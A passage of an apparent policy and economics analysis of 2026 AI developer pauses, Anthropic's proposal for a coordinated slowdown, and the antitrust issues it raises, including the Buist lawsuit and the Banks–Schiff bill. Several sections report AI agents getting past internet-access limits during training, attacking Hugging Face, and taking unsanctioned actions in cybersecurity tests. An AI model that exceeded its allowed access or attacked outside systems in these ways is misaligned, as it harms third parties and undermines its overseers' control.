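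### The second OpenAI pause and the shelved model

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and soon paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. After Altman's essay of 30 November, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* said it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

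The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' summary, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The Moveable Feed newsletter *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls the decision one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour. Shelving the model was probably also one of the year's costlier decisions, because OpenAI had expected to sell it within weeks.

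Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident. About a month later, thezvi judged it clearly the best model available and expected it to stay ahead at least until OpenAI's next versions. Google's Argon was still under evaluation then. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the Muse delay in mid-September and implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

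Limiting access usually costs a developer less than withholding a model, because approved customers still pay. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and in June it extended access to about 150 more organizations, including power and water companies (eido-askayo, 2026, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without similar safeguards. The restriction could therefore give the approved organizations time to repair their systems, but only until rivals caught up.

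### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. More than 100 technical employees were moving from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay.

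UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the pause, and that Amodei admitted these would make up for part of the delay. He also said that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

The delay in Amodei's essay may already have been public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes a delay that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus five weeks before the essay. Anthropic gave protection against theft as the reason there and didn't mention alignment. If this was the same delay, Amodei was mainly explaining more fully a decision that investors already knew about.

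He also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks this short wait could still prevent a runaway loop in which each model immediately starts improving the next. The cost depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If research goes $g$ times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of $w$ days sets the company back by

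$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

days of work at the new speed. With a new model that makes research 20 per cent faster, 14 days of waiting costs only 2.3 days of progress. If the new model doubles the speed, it costs seven. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, and 60 days would cost 10 days of progress in the first case and 30 in the second. The rule is therefore cheap now and would become expensive if AI began to do most of the research, which is when Anthropic would be most tempted to drop it.

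A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much more capable than people AI may become, and said developers could raise those limits as safety methods improved. They announced no new delay, but said the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they didn't say who would check whether companies kept to the limits, or what would happen if one didn't. It also reports their argument that without shared standards, a developer that slows down can't know whether others are doing the same.

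### What a delay costs Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of what a delay could cost. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) adds that about 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Many of them can cut their spending quickly if a rival offers something better, while Anthropic still has to pay for most of its computing power. Anthropic also warned investors that competitors without similar safety measures might improve their models faster, Yeni Şafak reports.

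A delay mainly threatens growth. If Anthropic released nothing for six months, it wouldn't necessarily lose four fifths of its sales, because many customers who move to the newest Claude model when it appears would have kept paying for the previous one.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 per cent more than in the second. Another quarter of growth at that rate would bring it to $24.4 billion. Suppose all of this growth depends on new models, and a six-week delay sets it back by half a quarter. Revenue would then be

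$$16.8 \times 1.45^{0.5} \approx 20.2$$

billion dollars, about $4 billion less. The real loss would be smaller if existing models continued to attract customers, but larger if customers left for a rival. It would also come months after the delay, because a model needs further training and testing after pretraining.

Anthropic could survive a loss of that size. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June. It raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

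Some safety measures reduce revenue without delaying anything. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Its revenue in that period was about $33 billion, so these customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If Anthropic caught such customers sooner, it would lose some of that money, though a few might stay and follow the rules.

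### Close rivals that slowed down anyway

The simplest race models predict that a developer with a close and hostile rival has little room for caution. OpenAI's August pause contradicts this, because Anthropic was close in quality, already had higher sales, and had not agreed to stop too.

A more complex race model can explain the pause. In Gan's scenario with three labs, a lab that decides alone will accept a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 8.3 per cent. One lab's delay provides a third of that reduction, so a two-week delay by one lab would have to cut the risk by about 1.4 per cent. Before July, OpenAI might have expected much less than that from two weeks of security work. An incident can change such an estimate in a day, even if the number of labs and the value of winning stay the same.

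The timing favours the technology account. The same few developers led the market in June and in September, but between those months OpenAI's agents attacked another company and Astra showed signs of Critical capability. OpenAI imposed its restrictions within days or weeks of these events. Anthropic also paused some of its training after its models got into outside systems.

The seriousness of the incidents doesn't fully explain how much each company paused. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models in cybersecurity tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI announced the broader pause that summer. The attack on Hugging Face may have been more alarming than anything in those tests,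 and the institute may have tested one model more than the other. Still, the companies' leaders must have had some choice about how to respond.

Market power explains Anthropic's November delay better than it explains OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic led OpenAI by at least three months on one programming test, so a six-week delay would use up at most half of that lead. The lead and its cash gave Anthropic room to wait, as the market-structure account predicts for a secure leader.

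OpenAI paused even though its large losses gave it less room to do so. Rose's finding that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents would not have led anyone to expect this pause. Access to investors' money may have mattered more to OpenAI than its current losses. Its sales didn't obviously suffer, since thezvi thought it was Anthropic that had struggled in the third quarter. OpenAI could keep selling existing models while it held back training, so any loss of customers might come later.

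### Lawsuits, investors and regulators

Both companies also had selfish reasons to be careful. After one attack on outsiders, a second would be harder to excuse in court or explain to customers. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business. In the earlier model of care, incidents like these raise $\lambda$, the share of the harm that a developer expects to bear itself.

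The share offering gave Anthropic a particular reason to avoid a scandal in the autumn, but also a reason to show fast growth, which a delay threatens. The offering can't explain OpenAI's pauses in the same way, because OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to list its own shares. It also doesn't easily explain Amodei's essay, which he published 11 days after the listing. That was too late to attract buyers to the offering, though a good reputation could still support the share price.

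Anthropic's legal form may also have made delay easier. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a public benefit corporation has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The managers of such a company can therefore defend a costly delay more easily than managers who answer only to shareholders. Anthropic had this legal form long before 2026, so the form might explain why the company was willing to delay but not why it did so in November.

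Regulation was a more immediate concern. The Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October, partly about the safety and security of its products. Companies that act before a regulator orders them to may avoid stricter rules, and may also influence the rules. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following the principles he wanted Congress to turn into law. If Congress adopts those principles, Anthropic will already have paid part of the cost of compliance, giving it a commercial advantage over rivals that still have to catch up, even if the law also makes everyone safer.

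### Why sceptics are unconvinced

Critics say the pauses were too short and too limited to matter much. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in August that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". OpenAI's research continued that month. Fortune (2026) reported in September that in mid-August OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. This is only limited evidence that the pause had little effect, because a researcher can run many small experiments while the largest and most expensive run is on hold.

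Another suspicion is that safety was a convenient excuse for pauses prompted by a shortage of computing power. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with his staff in September while heavy use of Astra was straining OpenAI's capacity. The company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A training pause frees processors for paying customers, so it can cost less during a shortage than at other times. But the August pause came before Astra's release, so demand for Astra can't explain it.

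Anthropic's motives are also open to question. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace its development on its own, beyond giving outside evaluators access, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The November delay counts somewhat against the first conclusion. However, Anthropic's business plan still depends on using AI to build better AI, according to thezvi, and a 14-day wait barely slows that work.

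Outsiders can't check most of what the companies said about their pauses. Anthropic's delay is better documented than the others because it is described in a prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements in one. But the prospectus doesn't show when pretraining would have started if the company had considered only profit. A company can announce a delay that it needed anyway, for example because its data or processors weren't ready.

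Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- **Computing records.** If OpenAI paused because of a shortage, processors should have moved from training to serving customers. If it paused for safety, more of them should have gone to monitoring and security tests, or stood idle.
- **Internal schedules.** A two-week pause that left every release date unchanged cost much less than one that moved them all. Schedules from before an incident would be more convincing than ones that a company reconstructed afterwards.
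- **Unannounced delays.** A company that mainly wants a good reputation has little reason to delay a model if nobody will hear about it. Independent evaluators working inside the company could find out whether it does.
- **Similar incidents under different competition.** If a developer pauses after an incident when it is far ahead but not when a rival is close behind, competition probably matters. If it pauses in both cases, the incident matters more.

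Anthropic's January deadline could provide some evidence of the last kind. Suppose a rival releases a better model before then, and Anthropic's security work isn't finished. If Anthropic started pretraining anyway, competitive pressure would be the most likely reason. If it waited longer, it would be delaying without the lead that made the first delay feasible.

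## The request for an antitrust waiver and the Buist lawsuit

Each company that paused in 2026 presented the pause as its own decision. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers also slow down together. The SCP paradigm suggests this should be feasible in an industry with so few leading firms, because collusion is easier with fewer sellers. Economists usually see that as a danger because sellers who can coordinate may agree to raise prices, and American antitrust law reflects the same concern. Amodei therefore asked the government for a waiver, and four customers sued within a week.

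### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause a few months earlier, in an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI that designs its own successors). In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two main reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up the development of new AI faster than safety research could follow, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate. The law firm Holland & Knight describes the three steps he proposed:

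1. Outside evaluators, from organizations such as METR, work inside each company with access much like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sit inside large banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits. For example, a model that can break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed alignment tests before its developer went further. Limits could also apply to the computing power used in training, the kind of training, and the use of AI to improve AI.
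3. Governments coordinate worldwide, including undemocratic ones, with inspections to check compliance.

A company can admit evaluators without consulting its competitors, but it needs their agreement to set common limits. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". He thought the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but would not have to join the companies' talks. A waiver for conversations would let companies compare test results, but it is less clear that it would let them agree on what to build and when, which common limits would require.

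OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all expressed support the same day. Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

Altman soon added that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start work. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express. On 14 September, President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and described the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

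### What the Buist plaintiffs allege

Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI) agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages (three times their losses).

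The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they hope to represent all paying users in the country. They argue that they are harmed because slower progress makes a subscription worth less than it would otherwise be, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

If 30 million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month for six months, the loss would be $180 million and the damages would be triple that, or $540 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one of the defendants. That is still a small sum for companies with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue, so an injunction against coordinating might matter more to them than the damages.

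Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need for AI to slow down but call the agreement a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between powerful companies control safety.

Almost all of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, his rivals' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's remark as confirmation. They argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent. They date the coordination to July, when leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

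However, agreeing with an essay isn't the same as agreeing to do something. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to describe facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Musk's three words don't commit xAI to anything specific. The weeks of talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are better evidence, but the companies may have discussed only security flaws. The request for a waiver is also ambiguous, since a company might ask for permission because it doesn't intend to act without it.

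The alleged slowdown is also difficult to find. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the plaintiffs filed their complaint, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident with one of its own agents. When Anthropic announced its delay in November, OpenAI did not announce a matching one. The plaintiffs might argue that the companies paused because of the alleged agreement, and internal documents could show whether they discussed the pauses beforehand. Press coverage has so far described only the filing, so the allegations remain untested.

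### How a court would judge a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban most business, since a promise to sell flour to one baker restrains the seller from selling the same flour to another. So the Supreme Court reads the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. A court would have to answer several questions to decide whether an alleged slowdown broke the law.

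*Did the companies agree?* Section 1 does not apply to a company that acts alone. It also doesn't reach tacit collusion.

Courts treat "naked restraints", such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or solely to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without examining the effects. Holland & Knight thinks a court could put a slowdown in this category because it limits the pace and quality of what the companies produce. Good motives would then be unlikely to help. In 1990, for example, the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by Washington lawyers who refused to take new cases defending poor clients until the city raised their fees, even though the old fees were low.

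A restraint may be lawful if it is ancillary to a legitimate joint project, meaning that it is part of the project and reasonably necessary to it. Judge William Howard Taft gave the classic explanation in 1898. Someone who sells a business may promise not to open a competing one next door, because otherwise nobody would pay much for the business. Similarly, three developers running a joint test of their models' hacking abilities might promise not to release a model during the test. A promise not to train any larger model for a year would go far beyond what the test required.

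If the restraint isn't illegal per se, the court applies the rule of reason to decide whether the restraint does more harm than good to competition. The plaintiffs first have to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by creating a common test that lets customers compare products. The plaintiffs can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would achieve the same benefits.

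Companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables are in a much stronger position under antitrust law than companies that agree on a timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some extra protection, including limiting liability to actual rather than treble damages if the partners notify the government, but it would not clearly protect an agreement on timetables.

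### Engineers, carmakers and safety

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned a code of ethics that barred engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless engineering and endanger the public. Many people now make the same argument about competition between AI developers.

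The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether competitive bidding made buildings less safe. Firms cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is harmful, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition. The Buist plaintiffs argue similarly that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

The decision leaves room for some safety rules. The society's ban covered simple projects as well as dangerous ones, and it kept information from clients who could have weighed price against quality themselves. A rule that required every developer to test for biological-weapons capability but left them free to compete on everything else would be easier to defend. The AI case also differs economically, because bystanders can't protect themselves by choosing a more careful developer. But the Court's reasoning does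 not obviously allow a judge to consider this.

The carmakers' case shows the opposite danger. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded over diesel exhaust-cleaning systems between 2009 and 2014. These systems inject a fluid called AdBlue to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies coordinated their tank sizes and assured each other that they would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

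The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The decision was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or market division. The Commission also told the companies which kinds of cooperation were acceptable, such as a standard filler neck for the tank.

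The distinction between a minimum and a maximum would also matter for AI. Suppose three developers, each deciding alone, would test a new model for 30, 45 and 90 days.

| Agreement | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 45 | 90 | 55 |
| At least 60 days | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| At most 60 days | 30 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| Exactly 60 days | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

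The carmakers' agreement resembles the third row. The fourth row is harder to classify because it raises the average level of care but makes the most careful developer less careful. A slowdown is even harder to classify because it sets a minimum level of care but also limits how good a product customers can buy.

### Is an exemption necessary?

Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson was the first senior official to respond. Speaking for himself, he said on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Bain would have recognized the concern, since an exemption would let the established firms cooperate and regulation could keep newcomers from taking advantage of that cooperation. But Ferguson's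 argument is about the companies' incentives, and the danger they describe might be real even if they would profit from the remedy.

Other current and former officials said existing law was enough. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that it already covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products and that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, according to an analysis published by Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, invited developers to discuss any specific concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to be a problem.

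That statement covered things like attack signatures and ways to block attacks, but not release dates or training budgets. One developer could probably tell another about a trick that makes models reveal how to build a weapon, but an agreement between them to release nothing until March would be much harder to defend legally. Lehane and Amodei may therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Lehane was defending safety talks and Amodei also wants agreed limits.

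Kanter's argument is more convincing for accidents than for misuse, because a safeguard against misuse may achieve little unless rivals have it too.

Smaller companies had a different objection. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere has a commercial interest in weakening the leaders, but his concern has precedent. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. They won by four votes. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from an antitrust suit by a plastic conduit manufacturer. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further than Gomez and calls the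 AI companies' request "a ruse".

Supporters of a safe harbour answer that legal uncertainty discourages even useful cooperation. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode argues that if companies can coordinate without legal risk, they lose their excuse for keeping quiet about threats. The Buist suit supports this argument because, even if Woodward and Kanter are right about the law, they can't stop customers from suing, and a policy statement would not bind a judge. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had talked for weeks without an exemption, so the risk evidently hadn't deterred them completely.

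In November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In April 2020, the department took less than a week to clear a plan by medical suppliers to cooperate on protective equipment during the pandemic.

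The experts disagreed about what guidance should allow. One objected to weighing safety benefits against harm to competition because the engineers' case arguably forbids it. If it does, the agencies could approve talks and joint tests but not a slowdown whose only benefit was safety. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent serious risks. The Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance in September, but in mid-November the experts were still discussing it as something the agencies might issue.

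### The Banks–Schiff carve-out

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed an antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay. Schiff's office announced it on 23 July in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presenting it mainly as a defence against distillation attacks. In these attacks, a foreign company sends an American model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

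The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would allow much more than sharing information about such attacks. Competitors could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. The agreement would have to address a listed risk, such as help with biological weapons, loss of human control, or AI that improves itself dangerously. The companies would also have to meet several conditions:

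- They must notify the head of the Antitrust Division in writing beforehand, giving the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need approval.
- Reducing the risk must be their exclusive purpose, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving any other.
- If someone sues them, they must prove their good faith and their purpose.
- The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement that is likely to increase security risks overall.

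Proving that safety was the only purpose could be difficult. A joint delay saves money and protects every participant from its rivals, so a plaintiff could always argue that safety was only part of the reason. The exemption might then fail in the cases where companies most needed it. The notices would also be confidential, so customers might not learn that the companies had agreed to hold back a product.

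The bill's explicit rule against price-fixing and dividing markets covers information sharing but not agreements to delay, although a price-fixing deal would presumably fail the exclusive-purpose test. Companies could also agree to limit testing. Such an agreement might be sensible for a test as risky as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, but it could equally become one like the carmakers'. The Attorney General's power to go to court would be the main protection against that.

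In June, Representative Bob Latta offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It would give the companies less security than the Senate bill. They would also have to notify the FTC, and they would lose the exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive, whereas under the Senate bill the government would have to make its case in court.

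Google endorsed the Senate bill, as did the Future of Life Institute and the action fund of the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the list of endorsers that Schiff's office published.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill. The House passed its version of the bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A motion to begin debate had failed 50 to 46 in July because of disputes over Iran and the overall budget. The sponsors of the AI exemption had modelled it on a 2015 law about sharing information on cyber threats, which was itself due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it. By mid-November Congress had enacted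 no exemption for AI companies, so ordinary antitrust law applied to anything they had agreed.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

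The accord is closer to Amodei's embedded evaluators than to his common limits. Each company can hire an auditor without agreeing with its rivals on how fast to work, so the antitrust risk is small. The accord doesn't provide a waiver. A president can discourage the Justice Department from suing, but only Congress can take away customers' right to sue.

A friendly administration has failed to protect companies from antitrust liability before. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and federal officials knew about it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity.

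A law that required every developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with each other. One bill before Congress, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. Companies may lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government since 1961, even when the petitioners hope to damage a competitor. Antitrust law therefore does little to prevent the barriers that worry Ferguson if Congress creates them.

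### Did having few developers make the talks possible?

The small number of leading AI developers probably made coordination easier. One essay and three replies on the same day covered most of the leading American developers. Four firms form only six pairs that need to trust each other, while 50 firms form 1,225. Even so, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not support a general slowdown, and the Buist plaintiffs did not name Meta as a defendant.

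The same four companies already led the field in November 2024, and none of them proposed common limits then, so the number of firms doesn't explain why the proposal came in September 2026. The main changes by 2026 were that AI was doing more of the research and that agents had attacked another company. This fits the technology account, although Amodei still had to decide to respond to those events with a public proposal.

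The number of firms also matters less for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Banks and hospitals share warnings about cyberattacks through organizations with hundreds or thousands of members, and each warning is useful even if some companies never join. The number matters more for an agreement to slow down, because a single firm that ignores it can undo much of the benefit.

### Cheating, entrants and China

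The earlier example based on Sutton's theory shows why a slowdown would be both profitable and fragile. Its three developers each spend $20 billion on better models and make no profit. If each cut its spending to $10 billion, they would keep the same customers and make $10 billion each. They would make this profit even if the slowdown did nothing for safety.

| | Profit of each developer that spends $10 billion | Profit of each developer that spends $20 billion |
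|---|---|---|
| Three developers, no agreement | – | $0 |
| All three keep an agreement | $10 billion | – |
| One of the three cheats | $2.4 billion | $15.1 billion |
| All three keep it, but a fourth enters | $0.3 billion | $9.1 billion |

Each developer in a safety agreement gains by cheating if the others don't notice. Embedded evaluators could detect cheating, which would make the agreement more credible. They would also be useful to a cartel, whose members also need to check on each other.

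Evaluators would not protect the agreement from a developer outside it. A fourth developer that spent $20 billion would lose $5 billion without the agreement but make $9.1 billion with it, so the agreement would encourage a newcomer to enter, and that entry would ruin the agreement. In practice entry takes time, as it did for xAI. The developers of Chinese open-weight models are a more immediate problem because they are already close behind.

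Amodei's proposal would not have bound Chinese developers at first. He wanted developers in democratic countries to coordinate before anyone sought a global agreement, and he also wanted to keep or widen the American lead over China. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily replied that a safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware.

How long a slowdown could last depends on the size of the lead and on how much the outsiders slow down too. If they are $L$ months behind, and the leaders and outsiders advance at fractions $u$ and $v$ of the leaders' normal speed, the outsiders catch up after

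$$T = \frac{L}{v-u}$$

months, provided that $v$ is greater than $u$. Take a lead of three months, as in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for open models. If the leaders work at half speed and the outsiders at full speed, the outsiders catch up in six months. If the outsiders drop to three quarters of full speed, it takes 12 months, and if they drop to half, they never catch up.

Outsiders would probably slow down somewhat, because they learn from the leaders' published research and their models' answers. The Banks–Schiff bill could reduce $v$ further by helping American companies work together against distillation. That would let a slowdown last longer, but it would also protect those companies from their cheapest competitors.
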